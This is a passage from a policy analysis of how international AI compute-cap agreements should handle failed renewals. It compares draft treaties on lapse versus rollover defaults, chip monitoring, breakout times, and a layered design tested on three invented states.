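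A fourth proposal, Plan A, limits capability instead. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### What the drafts say about a failed renewal

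| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not stated | Unlimited | Five years |
| Who revises the terms | A conference of the parties, at least once a year | The United States and China, by consensus | The parties, on proposals from a new organisation |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| If the parties cannot agree | Not stated | The old thresholds stay | Extension by two years or termination, if they can agree on either |

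Under MIRI's text, the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration". Its governing body, the Executive Council, would at first consist of the United States and China, and "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." This amounts to a rollover, although MIRI does not present it as a rule for deadlocks. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once, but the change would end after thirty days unless both governments approved it, so a deadlock would limit an urgent cut to thirty days.

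Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies that will be updated over time" and expects dangerous systems to need less computing power as algorithms improve. Yet his draft has no voting rule for the annual review and no default if the review fails. The original thresholds would presumably stand, because nothing in the text ends them. A future agency is meant to adjust them, but the parties commit only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. The draft would avoid a long ratification gap by entering into force 60 days after the second ratification, whereas the Doha Amendment needed 144 acceptances.

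Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties do not accept the conditions, "they may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". He names no default if they cannot agree on either option. Since he recommends that the agreement end after five years, the limit would presumably lapse.

All three drafts allow a state to withdraw because of extraordinary events. MIRI's would also require a withdrawing state to give up or disable all its large chip clusters. A major power seems very unlikely to do so, and the drafters concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to create in practice, citing North Korea's exit from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

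### Chips are ready on the day the limits end

AI chips could switch to prohibited training much faster than the United States and Russia could load all their stored warheads. MIRI's draft lets owners keep using their chips in monitored facilities, for example to run existing models, so large data centres would already have power and staff when the limits ended.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach that total in under three hours and could complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Real training runs lose efficiency when they use so many chips, and developers need time to prepare data and code. These delays would still be short compared with the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.

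The drafters acknowledge that if states decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because people could still use existing AI models safely. The limit on chip production is meant to prevent a stockpile, but the council can impose it only by consensus. A deadlock between the United States and China would therefore also block the measure that would make a later lapse less dangerous.

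Finke warns that developers who are confident that a limit will not be renewed can prepare for a larger effort before it expires, and that the expiry date gives companies a focus for lobbying governments. A state that has built more data centres by then would also fare better if talks failed, so it may hold out longer, as the krill fleets' governments may have done.

### A frozen cap allows more each year

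A fish quota that stays in force too long can become too strict when the stock recovers. A frozen compute cap has the opposite problem. Developers keep finding algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If efficiency rises by a factor *a* each year, a cap that does not change for 18 months permits *a*^1.5 times as much effective compute at the end:

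$$3^{1.5}\approx 5.2 \qquad\qquad 6^{1.5}\approx 14.7$$

If the cap lapses and the largest training runs grow 2.5-fold a year from the old limit, they will use about four times as many operations after 18 months. Combined with the 5.2-fold gain from better algorithms over the same period, this gives about 20 times the effective compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Frozen cap, after 18 months | Lapse, hardware growing 2.5-fold a year | Lapse, hardware growing fourfold a year |
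|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.2 | 20.5 | 41.6 |
| Sixfold | 14.7 | 58.1 | 117.6 |

The lapse columns include only growth during the deadlock. Developers that already have many chips can jump far above the cap immediately, so these figures are better read as minimums if a race occurs.

Only the threefold rate is based on a measured trend. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study, which found that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability had fallen by about a factor of three each year. That rate is an average, and progress comes in jumps. The same study estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A single discovery of that size during a deadlock would weaken the cap more than 18 months of average progress would.

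The sixfold rate is an assumption about a faster period, which could come if AI systems did more of the research. Anthropic warned in June that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University. The 2.5-fold rate for hardware is also an assumption, and probably a cautious one. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. A 2024 estimate in MIRI's reference list is that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, though that growth also depends on how much developers spend on their largest runs.

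The threefold rate could also be too high under an agreement, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments and a cap would restrict the larger ones. MIRI's draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. If such a ban halved the pace of improvement, effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold in 18 months instead of 5.2-fold. Enforcing the ban would be difficult. The drafters consider monitoring feasible because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

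In concrete terms, after 18 months of threefold gains, a developer using 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that would have needed 5.2 × 10²⁴ at the start. That is roughly what OpenAI used to train its open model gpt-oss-120b. A longer freeze is visible in the proposals themselves, since Miotti and MIRI published the same ceiling two years apart. At the threefold rate it allowed about nine times as much effective compute the second time. (The comparison is approximate, because the two drafts count operations at different levels of numerical precision.)

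The limit on unmonitored chips goes out of date in the same way. After 18 months, about three H100s could do what 16 did at the start, and after two and a half years one would be enough. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.

States could stay within a frozen cap every year, and so pass the first of the four tests, while the models they trained became much more capable. A government that wants more freedom to train can therefore refuse every proposal to lower the threshold and wait, without needing to win a vote.

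### Chips that are missing from the register

MIRI's draft would require a running count of AI chips. States would have 120 days to find and register their large clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Each entry depends on earlier ones, so a break in monitoring would affect every later count.

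If monitoring stopped for 18 months while the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would become about four times as large, and about three quarters of the chips would never have been registered. If the stock grew fourfold a year, the unregistered share would be seven eighths. It would be higher if owners also retired old chips.

Monitoring could stop even if the agreement stayed in force. The Executive Council needs consensus to adopt the technical body's budget, appoint its head, or approve any challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site). A state that wanted less scrutiny could block these decisions without withdrawing or breaking a limit, much as Russia and China have kept the UN's Iran sanctions panel from working.

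Inspectors would then have to search for the missing chips, and their success would depend mostly on the size of the cluster. The first two columns below give MIRI's estimates. The third extends the drafters' calculation for 16 chips to larger clusters, assuming they are equally efficient.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, because of its size and power use | 3 hours |
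| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably locate it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | About 4 months |

A cluster that inspectors might miss could therefore break the cap within two weeks. It could not match the largest developers, since a run 100 times larger would take 1,000 H100s more than three years, but this limit would matter less if training were spread over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of inspection methods, notes that such decentralised training has been increasingly successful and makes hidden clusters harder to find through inspections. Whistleblowers and chain-of-custody records, which follow each chip from owner to owner, could still work. But a gap in monitoring would break the chain of custody, so it would do the most harm to the method best suited to small clusters.

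A recount could start from company sales records, if governments could get them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines used to produce them, so the two companies' records would show where many of the missing chips went. China's growing domestic supply chain would be harder for outsiders to trace. AI chips typically last only a few years, so unrecorded ones would matter less over time, though perhaps not before the deadlock had weakened the cap.

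Plan A would track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited sites, according to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, more than enough for one very large data centre. According to the same summary, the necessary verification technology would take one or two years to develop. MIRI's team expects secure monitoring mechanisms built into the chips to take two to five years. It thinks adding such devices to existing chips might take only one or two years, provided states are already tracking the chips. Both estimates are judgments about equipment that nobody has yet used between rival governments.

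### How much time would the other side have?

Estimates of breakout time vary widely because they assume different starting points.

| Starting point | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider has obtained chips but has to build a data centre | 4 to 12 months | Finke |
| The United States pauses alone | About 6 months until a Chinese company catches up | Scher and colleagues |
| Both sides pause, then the follower secretly restarts | 12 months at first, 7.1 after an 18-month pause | Gan |
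| The same, but the follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months at first | Gan |
| States have already decommissioned their chips and factories | A decade or more | Scher and colleagues |

Finke bases his range on construction records. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months. He therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. A party that already has data centres would not need that time, so his figure is a poor guide to a breakout by the United States or China.

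Of the estimates here, only Gan's tracks how the time available changes during a pause. In the model, a follower six months behind makes most of its initial progress by learning from the leader, but it learns more slowly as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Installed computing power meanwhile keeps doubling every six months. A follower that restarts in secret later therefore does its own research faster and reaches the leader sooner, even though the visible gap has not changed.

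Inspectors must work harder to deter cheating when the response window is shorter. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both keep to the pause, 3.2 to a country that breaks out successfully, and 1.0 if they race. A cheater who is caught in time gets only the 1.0 points for racing, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. Reaching that chance within the window requires a rate of 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause and 0.054 after 18 months. The gain from cooperating justifies a rate of at most 0.056, which the required rate passes after 18.9 months.

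On these assumptions, an 18-month deadlock would end less than a month before cooperation stopped being worthwhile. If the other side needed one month to restart its own programme, that point would come after 14.8 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan stresses that the payoffs are illustrative and that the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last.

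In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower advanced would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On the other hand, Gan assumes that a compliant pause freezes capability completely, whereas a FLOP cap would let both sides keep improving their algorithms.

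## How does each default perform on a compute cap?

A lapse would free chips already in data centres from the cap, while a rollover would keep the same limit in force, though it would restrain less each year. The table below applies the four tests to the four default rules and to a reduced rollover. A deadlock and a ratification gap have separate rows because provisional application needs an agreed text, so the rules rank differently in the two cases.

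E marks a verdict that at least one of the earlier cases supports, and A marks one that rests on analogy, a formal model or arithmetic. No state has ever been subject to a compute cap, so even the E verdicts are extrapolated from results for fish, coffee, IMF votes, emissions or warheads.

| Default and type of stall | Does the cap hold? | Does monitoring continue? | Do states still have a reason to agree? | Do dissatisfied states stay? |
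|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse, deadlock | No. The krill catch more than doubled where the limit ended (E) | Only if it has a separate legal basis, as krill reporting did (E) | Little. Those who expect to gain can wait, as with coffee (E) | Yes, but in a body without limits, as with coffee (E) |
| Lapse, ratification gap | Only where domestic law already matches the new limit, as in the EU (E) | Yes, if the parties decide so, as in Doha (E) | Little. The Doha Amendment took eight years (E) | Some never accept the new text, as with Ukraine (E) |
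| Rollover, deadlock | Yes in number, as with the krill total (E), but better algorithms weaken it (A) | Yes, if its budget rolls over too (A) | Little. The whaling ban has stood for forty years (E) | Not always. Japan left the whaling commission (E) |
| Rollover, ratification gap | Yes, at the old level (A) | Yes, on the same condition (A) | Little. Congress took five years over IMF quotas (E) | Mostly, as in the IMF (E) |
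| Reduced rollover, deadlock | Yes, with fewer chips in use (A) | As under a full rollover (A) | Some, since every state loses by waiting (A) | Less often, since a growing state loses more (A) |
| Reduced rollover, ratification gap | Yes (A) | As under a full rollover (A) | Some, but the cut also hits states that have ratified (A) | Less often, for that reason (A) |
| Provisional application, deadlock | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available |
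| Provisional application, ratification gap | Yes, for states that consent (A) | Yes, and new checks can start at once (A) | Less. The GATT stayed provisional for decades (E) | A state can leave quickly, as Russia left the Energy Charter Treaty (E) |
| Informal adherence, deadlock | While the limit costs little, as with warheads in 2026 (E) | Only from outside, mainly by satellite (E) | Little. No talks on warhead limits have followed (E) | A government can end its pledge at will (A) |
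| Informal adherence, ratification gap | While the limit costs little, as under SALT II (E) | Only from outside (E) | Little. The Senate never voted on SALT II (E) | A government can end its pledge, as Reagan did (E) |

In a deadlock, the reduced rollover performs slightly better than the full rollover, followed by informal adherence and then lapse. Its lead is small because the cut that pushes states to agree also gives a growing state more reason to leave. In a ratification gap, provisional application performs best because governments have already accepted the new quotas. The reduced rollover performs worse than the full rollover there because it penalizes states that have ratified for delays by those that have not. Drafters could limit the cut to states that have not yet accepted the new text.

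The krill catch limit is the best evidence that rolling over a cap can work, since the fleets stopped close to the limit even after the agreement on dividing it had lapsed. But a compute cap loosens with time, unlike a krill limit. The krill secretariat could also close the fishery by itself, whereas no draft AI agreement gives an international body a similar power without the consent of both large states.

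Informal adherence would probably do worse on compute than its E marks suggest, because a breach would be much quicker than with warheads. Satellites can find a large data centre without showing what its chips are computing.

### How long should the limits last?

Researchers who write about AI agreements disagree about which default suits a compute cap. Scher and colleagues would set no end date, because they think the world may need decades to make superintelligence safe. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the Executive Council could amend it, and only by consensus. Scher and colleagues see the difficulty of amendment as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them.

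Finke prefers a fixed term of five years, as a stopgap until the parties have better conditions for ending the agreement. He grades ways of ending an agreement on four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed end date scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy. An agreement without any exit condition scores better on accuracy and worse on sovereignty. Finke had no model for the better conditions, because none of the treaties he surveyed, from the 1922 naval limits to the Paris Agreement, sets out when it has achieved its purpose and should end.

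Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12. His notice period would be in the shortest third of those in 86 international agreements that an earlier study compared. He includes a withdrawal clause mainly because a state outside the agreement might catch up, and would recommend leaving the clause out if no such state existed.

Plan A proposes a pause with a planned restart. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the breakdown of a deal as a greater danger than secret projects and calls for preparing measures in advance that would make computing power easier to control after a breakdown. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the parties would reach a deal at all. He argues that Washington would reject a plan that gave Chinese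 firms time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. This is one commentator's judgment of how each side would react, published on his personal blog.

Part of this disagreement comes from choosing one expiry date for the whole agreement. An agreement could ban very large training runs permanently and divide chips for only five years.

### A design in four layers

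An agreement could give each part its own rule:

- The cap and the monitoring have no end date.
- The shares run for five years, then roll over at a slightly reduced level until the parties agree on new ones.
- Any new text that governments sign applies provisionally from the day of signature.
- Each state's own law forbids training above the cap and requires a licence for large runs below it. The law stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

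Suppose the agreement has two caps. One limits every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, whoever carries it out, and the other limits the number of AI chips in use worldwide. Only the chip cap is divided into shares, because a limit on each training run sets no total to divide.

The drafts already contain part of the domestic layer. Scher and colleagues would require each party to create or empower an agency to track researchers in neighbouring fields and punish banned research, and to pass any laws this requires. The same agency could license training runs. For penalties, Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures.

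### Eighteen months without a deal

This example tests the design on three invented states, A, B and C. The chip cap equals 10 million H100s, divided into 100 points of 100,000 each. A has 50 points, B has 40 and C, which is growing fast, has 10. The shares expire while B is demanding five of A's points and A is refusing. Under the fallback, each state must seal 2 per cent of its quota on the first day and another 2 per cent of the original quota every six months. Inspectors hold the sealed chips, and no other state can use them.

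C could also leave. We assume that A and B would then stop selling it chips, so it could run only 6 points at first, but that its own industry would multiply this figure by 2.5 each year.

| Month | Points in use (A / B / C) | Points C could run alone | Effective compute of the largest legal run | Gan's catch-up time if chip stocks kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 / 39.2 / 9.8 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 months |
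| 6 | 48 / 38.4 / 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 47 / 37.6 / 9.4 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 46 / 36.8 / 9.2 | 23.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 months |

The fourth column assumes threefold yearly gains from algorithms. The last column is from Gan and applies to a follower that starts six months behind. The other figures are calculated from invented inputs, so they show how the layers interact but not when a real collapse would happen.

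On the first day, A seals 100,000 chips, B 80,000 and C 20,000. The limit on training runs and the licences that companies hold stay the same. If the regime lapsed instead, a single data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a run a thousand times the limit by about month 4.

Nothing visible happens in months 1 and 2. The chip register needs its first update in month 3, and inspectors can update it only if they are still being paid. If the budget needed consensus, the quarrel between A and B could block their pay. The design therefore needs a budget that continues automatically and a director who stays in office until the council agrees on a successor.

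By the second cut, in month 6, A has lost very little from the delay. If the dispute lasts the full 18 months, A will have gone without 100,000 chips for the first six months, 200,000 for the next six and 300,000 for the last six, a total of 300,000 chip-years. Giving B five points for a five-year term would take 2.5 million chip-years from A. On these figures, A could hold out for nearly five years before it lost as much by waiting as by conceding. Cuts of 10 per cent at each step would shorten that to two years, but by then 40 per cent of every state's quota would be sealed.

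The design fails first with C, which from month 6.2 could run more chips outside the agreement than inside it. The cut has little effect on this date, which would be month 6.7 under a full rollover and month 5.3 with the 10 per cent steps. C's incentive to leave comes mainly from its share staying frozen while the industry grows.

If C gives notice in month 6, Finke's four-month notice period would free it in month 10, when it could run about 1.3 million chips. Fewer than a tenth of them could complete a run a thousand times over the limit by month 14, not counting preparation time. A and B would then have to choose between restarting their own programmes and forcing C to stop. Under the 12 months that Scher and colleagues propose, C would still be subject to inspection when the talks between A and B ended in month 18. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between the United States and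 China alone, without global enforcement, to be undermined by the next closest developer in a couple of years. C could do this sooner in this example, partly because it already has large data centres.

If C stays, the largest legal run in month 12 has three times the effective compute it had at the start, so the cap on training has weakened even though nobody has exceeded it. The chip quotas help because Gan's catch-up time shrinks only when computing power keeps growing during the pause. If the chip cap holds, that growth stops, and the catch-up time should stay at 12 months or more. Gan did not model a chip cap, but in his scenarios halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the initial catch-up time to 13.3 months. The protection covers only registered chips, and his model leaves out algorithmic improvements during the pause.

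It also assumes a clear leader. If B trailed A by six months but had as much computing power, Gan's agreement would fail from the start unless monitoring cost about half his baseline. No default rule would fix that, though a further term might help. Gan estimates that a verified promise to match each other's safety research would extend the period in which his agreement is worth keeping from 18.9 months to 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and cheating less attractive.

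Months 13 to 17 test the domestic layer. The longer the talks last, the more AI companies in A and B will lobby to end the licensing laws. European emission limits held through an eight-year gap because the EU had its own law, while Australia's new government repealed its carbon price within two years. A government that controls its legislature can change the law faster than one that must win a vote, so A will know that this layer may bind it much more tightly than B.

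In month 18 the three states sign a new text that gives A 45 points, B 42 and C 13. If all of them apply it provisionally, the total returns to 100 the same day. If A has to wait for its parliament, it keeps its fallback of 46 while B and C move up to their new shares, and the total reaches 101. Under a full rollover A would have kept 50 and the total would have been 105, so the earlier cuts reduce the overshoot from 5 points to 1. A clause could remove the remaining overshoot by delaying a state's increase until the matching reductions begin.

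### Frozen shares and the rising state

Shares based on how many chips each state owns on signing day reward the states that built fastest, and every later deadlock extends that reward. Governments that expect a cap would have a reason to buy chips before they sign. The run limit reduces the reward, because A's 50 points do not entitle it to train a stronger model than C, but being able to use and sell more AI is still a large advantage. Basing the shares on an outside measure such as population or output would break the link with past building, but the parties would then fight over the formula, as IMF members do. The objection still applies, and so does Friedman's, since any division is also a decision about relative power.

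A state in C's position may refuse terms that have no end date, or accept them and leave later. In the 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States or Britain. According to Finke, the treaty was to run for at least about 14 years, and any one member could end it after that by giving notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended for every member two years later. Finke still calls the treaty a relative success, but its history supports his view that states will want a way out.

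Drafters could make only the cap permanent and have the shares come up for renewal every five years. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons offers a model. Its original term was 25 years, after which the members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They could not choose to let it lapse, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons thus got a date on which others would have to listen to them, without the limits being set to expire.

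That may persuade a state to sign but not to stay. The design could give C an extra point every six months instead of the cuts, but in the example this delays its exit by less than two months and gives C a reason to prolong the talks. Seats also help, and Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council add members, but each new seat adds a veto. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely, which would remove some vetoes but probably offend the states left out.

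Reducing C's starting capacity outside the agreement works better. If A and B could hold it to 3 points instead of 6, C would not pass its quota until about month 15. Export controls might achieve this while the supply of advanced chips remains concentrated, but they would also confirm C's suspicion that the agreement exists to contain it.

### A number that goes out of date

A permanent cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would become less strict as algorithms improve, because developers could train more capable models with the same compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ceiling for training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the strictest of these ceilings would be as permissive in a little over six years as the loosest is today. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which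 catalogued how much compute past discoveries needed, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

If the trends in the same study continue, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of computing power will need about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, so a strict cap near that level might still slow research. This estimate extrapolates from past discoveries, though, and researchers who face a cap would look for experiments that need less computing power.

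A more direct reply is to lower the limit on a schedule unless the parties agree otherwise. Dividing it by three each year would take it from 10²⁴ to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP after 18 months. If algorithms improved at the same rate, the largest legal run would be no more capable than at the start. Progress could be faster or slower than the schedule assumes, so it would be better to tie the limit to an outside measure of progress. Scher and colleagues would have their technical body test new models and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need revising. Drafters could also reverse the draft's thirty-day rule for emergency changes, so that the technical body's lower number would stand unless both governments rejected it. The Iran deal reversed the vote on sanctions in a similar way.

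A falling limit still has two problems. It puts pressure only on states that want to train larger models, and the more cautious side could simply let it fall. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall at the same rate, making the inspectors' work harder every year.

### Stockpiles and legislatures

A state that fears the fallback will prepare for it. Chinese firms ordered chips early when they expected new American export controls, according to *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. Governments could also stockpile before a treaty deadline, by buying chips they do not register or by storing parts that do not yet count as chips. The layered design weakens the motive to do so because no race begins on the expiry date. Some motive remains, since hidden chips would make the cuts painless and would be worth most if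 the whole agreement failed. Counting chips as they leave the factory would catch ordinary hoarding. Basing the cuts on a register several years old would stop a state from inflating its quota at the last minute, but neither measure would help with chips bought before the agreement existed.

The sealed chips are a stockpile. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning by the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an agreement could make AI advance very fast once the agreement ended. In the example, the fallback adds little to this danger because only 8 points are sealed after 18 months, while 92 points are running and could switch to training just as quickly. Large cuts would add more to the danger because they would seal more chips.

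Some writers would respond to a breakdown by making the chips unusable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* mentions "mutually assured compute destruction", and Scher and colleagues suggest kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large clusters. Such switches would remove most of the gain from leaving, but they would also give each government a way to cripple the other's AI industry by surprise. A state as distrustful as A or B seems unlikely to accept them early on.

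Legislatures may refuse all of this. A treaty without an end date binds future parliaments to limits that the present one chose, and automatic reductions would let a foreign body's calculations change what domestic companies may do. The US Congress has held up an IMF reform that takes nothing from American companies, and would scrutinize one that does much more closely. A permanent licensing law gives up less control than a permanent treaty, because the legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. Congress has accepted lasting control of a dangerous technology before, since the American atomic energy law has no general expiry date. But in 1946 the government owned nearly all of that technology, and no private industry stood to lose from the controls.

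If a legislature insists on an end date for its own law, that date should be far from the treaty's, so that one failed vote cannot end both at once. The licensing law could also authorise the agency to adopt new limits by regulation. Provisional application would then need an administrative order instead of a new statute, and a government that signed in month 18 could apply the text within weeks. Legislators may well see this clause as the largest concession, because they would give up the kind of vote that Congress has used to delay IMF quota changes.
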